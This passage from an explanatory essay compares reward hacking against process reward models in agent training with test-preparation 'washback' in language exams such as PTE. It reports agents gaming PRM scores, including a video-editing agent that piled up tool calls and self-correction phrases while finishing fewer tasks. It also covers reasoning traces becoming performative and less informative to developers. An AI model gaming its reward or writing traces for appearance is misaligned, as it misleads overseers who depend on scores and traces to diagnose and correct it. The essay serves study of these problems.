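With a constant weight, the agent made more than three times as many tool calls as the agent trained on outcomes alone, and often used up its budget. Almost all of the reduced weight's advantage over outcome-only training came from the longest type of task, which was adding sound and transitions to a rough edit. The score on that task rose from 0.201 to 0.293. The researchers tested each agent four times but don't report repeating the training, so chance could explain some of the difference.

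They also saw the outcome scores fall in the first run before choosing when to reduce the weight, and the PRM's own scores would not have shown that fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the same point about stopping rules in general: true quality may start to fall before the reward levels off, so the developer needs separate evidence of quality.

A developer can check a policy's accuracy as often as necessary on problems with known answers, whereas a testing agency can only estimate a candidate's true command of English by giving more tests. Researchers used such accuracy checks to discover that reward and accuracy had diverged.

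A developer who discovers that a policy has gamed the PRM can restore an earlier version of the policy, repair the PRM and train again, whereas Pearson can't make candidates forget a template. This advantage is much smaller for proofs, research or other work without an answer key, because the developer may not find out that anything has gone wrong.

### How scoring changes preparation and reasoning

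Washback is the effect of a test on the teaching and learning that people do to prepare for it. Green distinguishes its intensity from its direction. Intensity depends mainly on how important and difficult people think the test is, while direction depends partly on the test's design. If a test closely resembles real use of the language, preparing for it should also teach the language.

Zou and colleagues use the measurement researcher Messick's classification of test preparation. Preparation can improve the ability that the test measures, remove obstacles such as unfamiliar question types, or teach tricks that raise the score without the ability. The first two kinds make scores more accurate or leave their accuracy unchanged. The same is true when a policy learns to mark its final answer clearly. Its higher score is fair even though its mathematics has not improved.

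The evidence on whether better test design can prevent harmful washback is mixed. Green also describes the opposing view that when people's life chances depend on a test, they will memorise whatever might help, and the test's format makes little difference. Knoch and colleagues found some support for this in Australia, where PTE scores count towards permanent residency. They argue that the demanding requirements encourage candidates to use any strategy they think will work, whether or not it helps them learn English.

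After Pearson began detecting templates, more online coaches told candidates to answer the actual question. Nobody has shown that candidates' English improved as a result. Green criticizes washback research for often describing how people prepare without measuring what they learn.

For a policy, the equivalent effect is on the reasoning trace. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that rewarding a trace for how it looks can make it less informative about how the model reached its answer. Tiwari and colleagues warn of "performative reasoning" that has the style of mathematics without the logic.

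In one small example, adding a PRM with a constant weight made a video-editing agent use self-correction phrases more often, even though it finished far fewer tasks. The agent with the best score used such phrases even more often, so their frequency is a poor guide to how well an agent is working. The researchers did not check whether any of the corrections were valid.

This kind of washback can do more harm to a developer than producing a misleading score. Essay markers need only judge the essay in front of them, but developers also read reasoning traces to find out why a model made a mistake or whether it is gaming its reward. If training has taught the policy to write whatever a PRM scores highly, the trace becomes less useful for both purposes.
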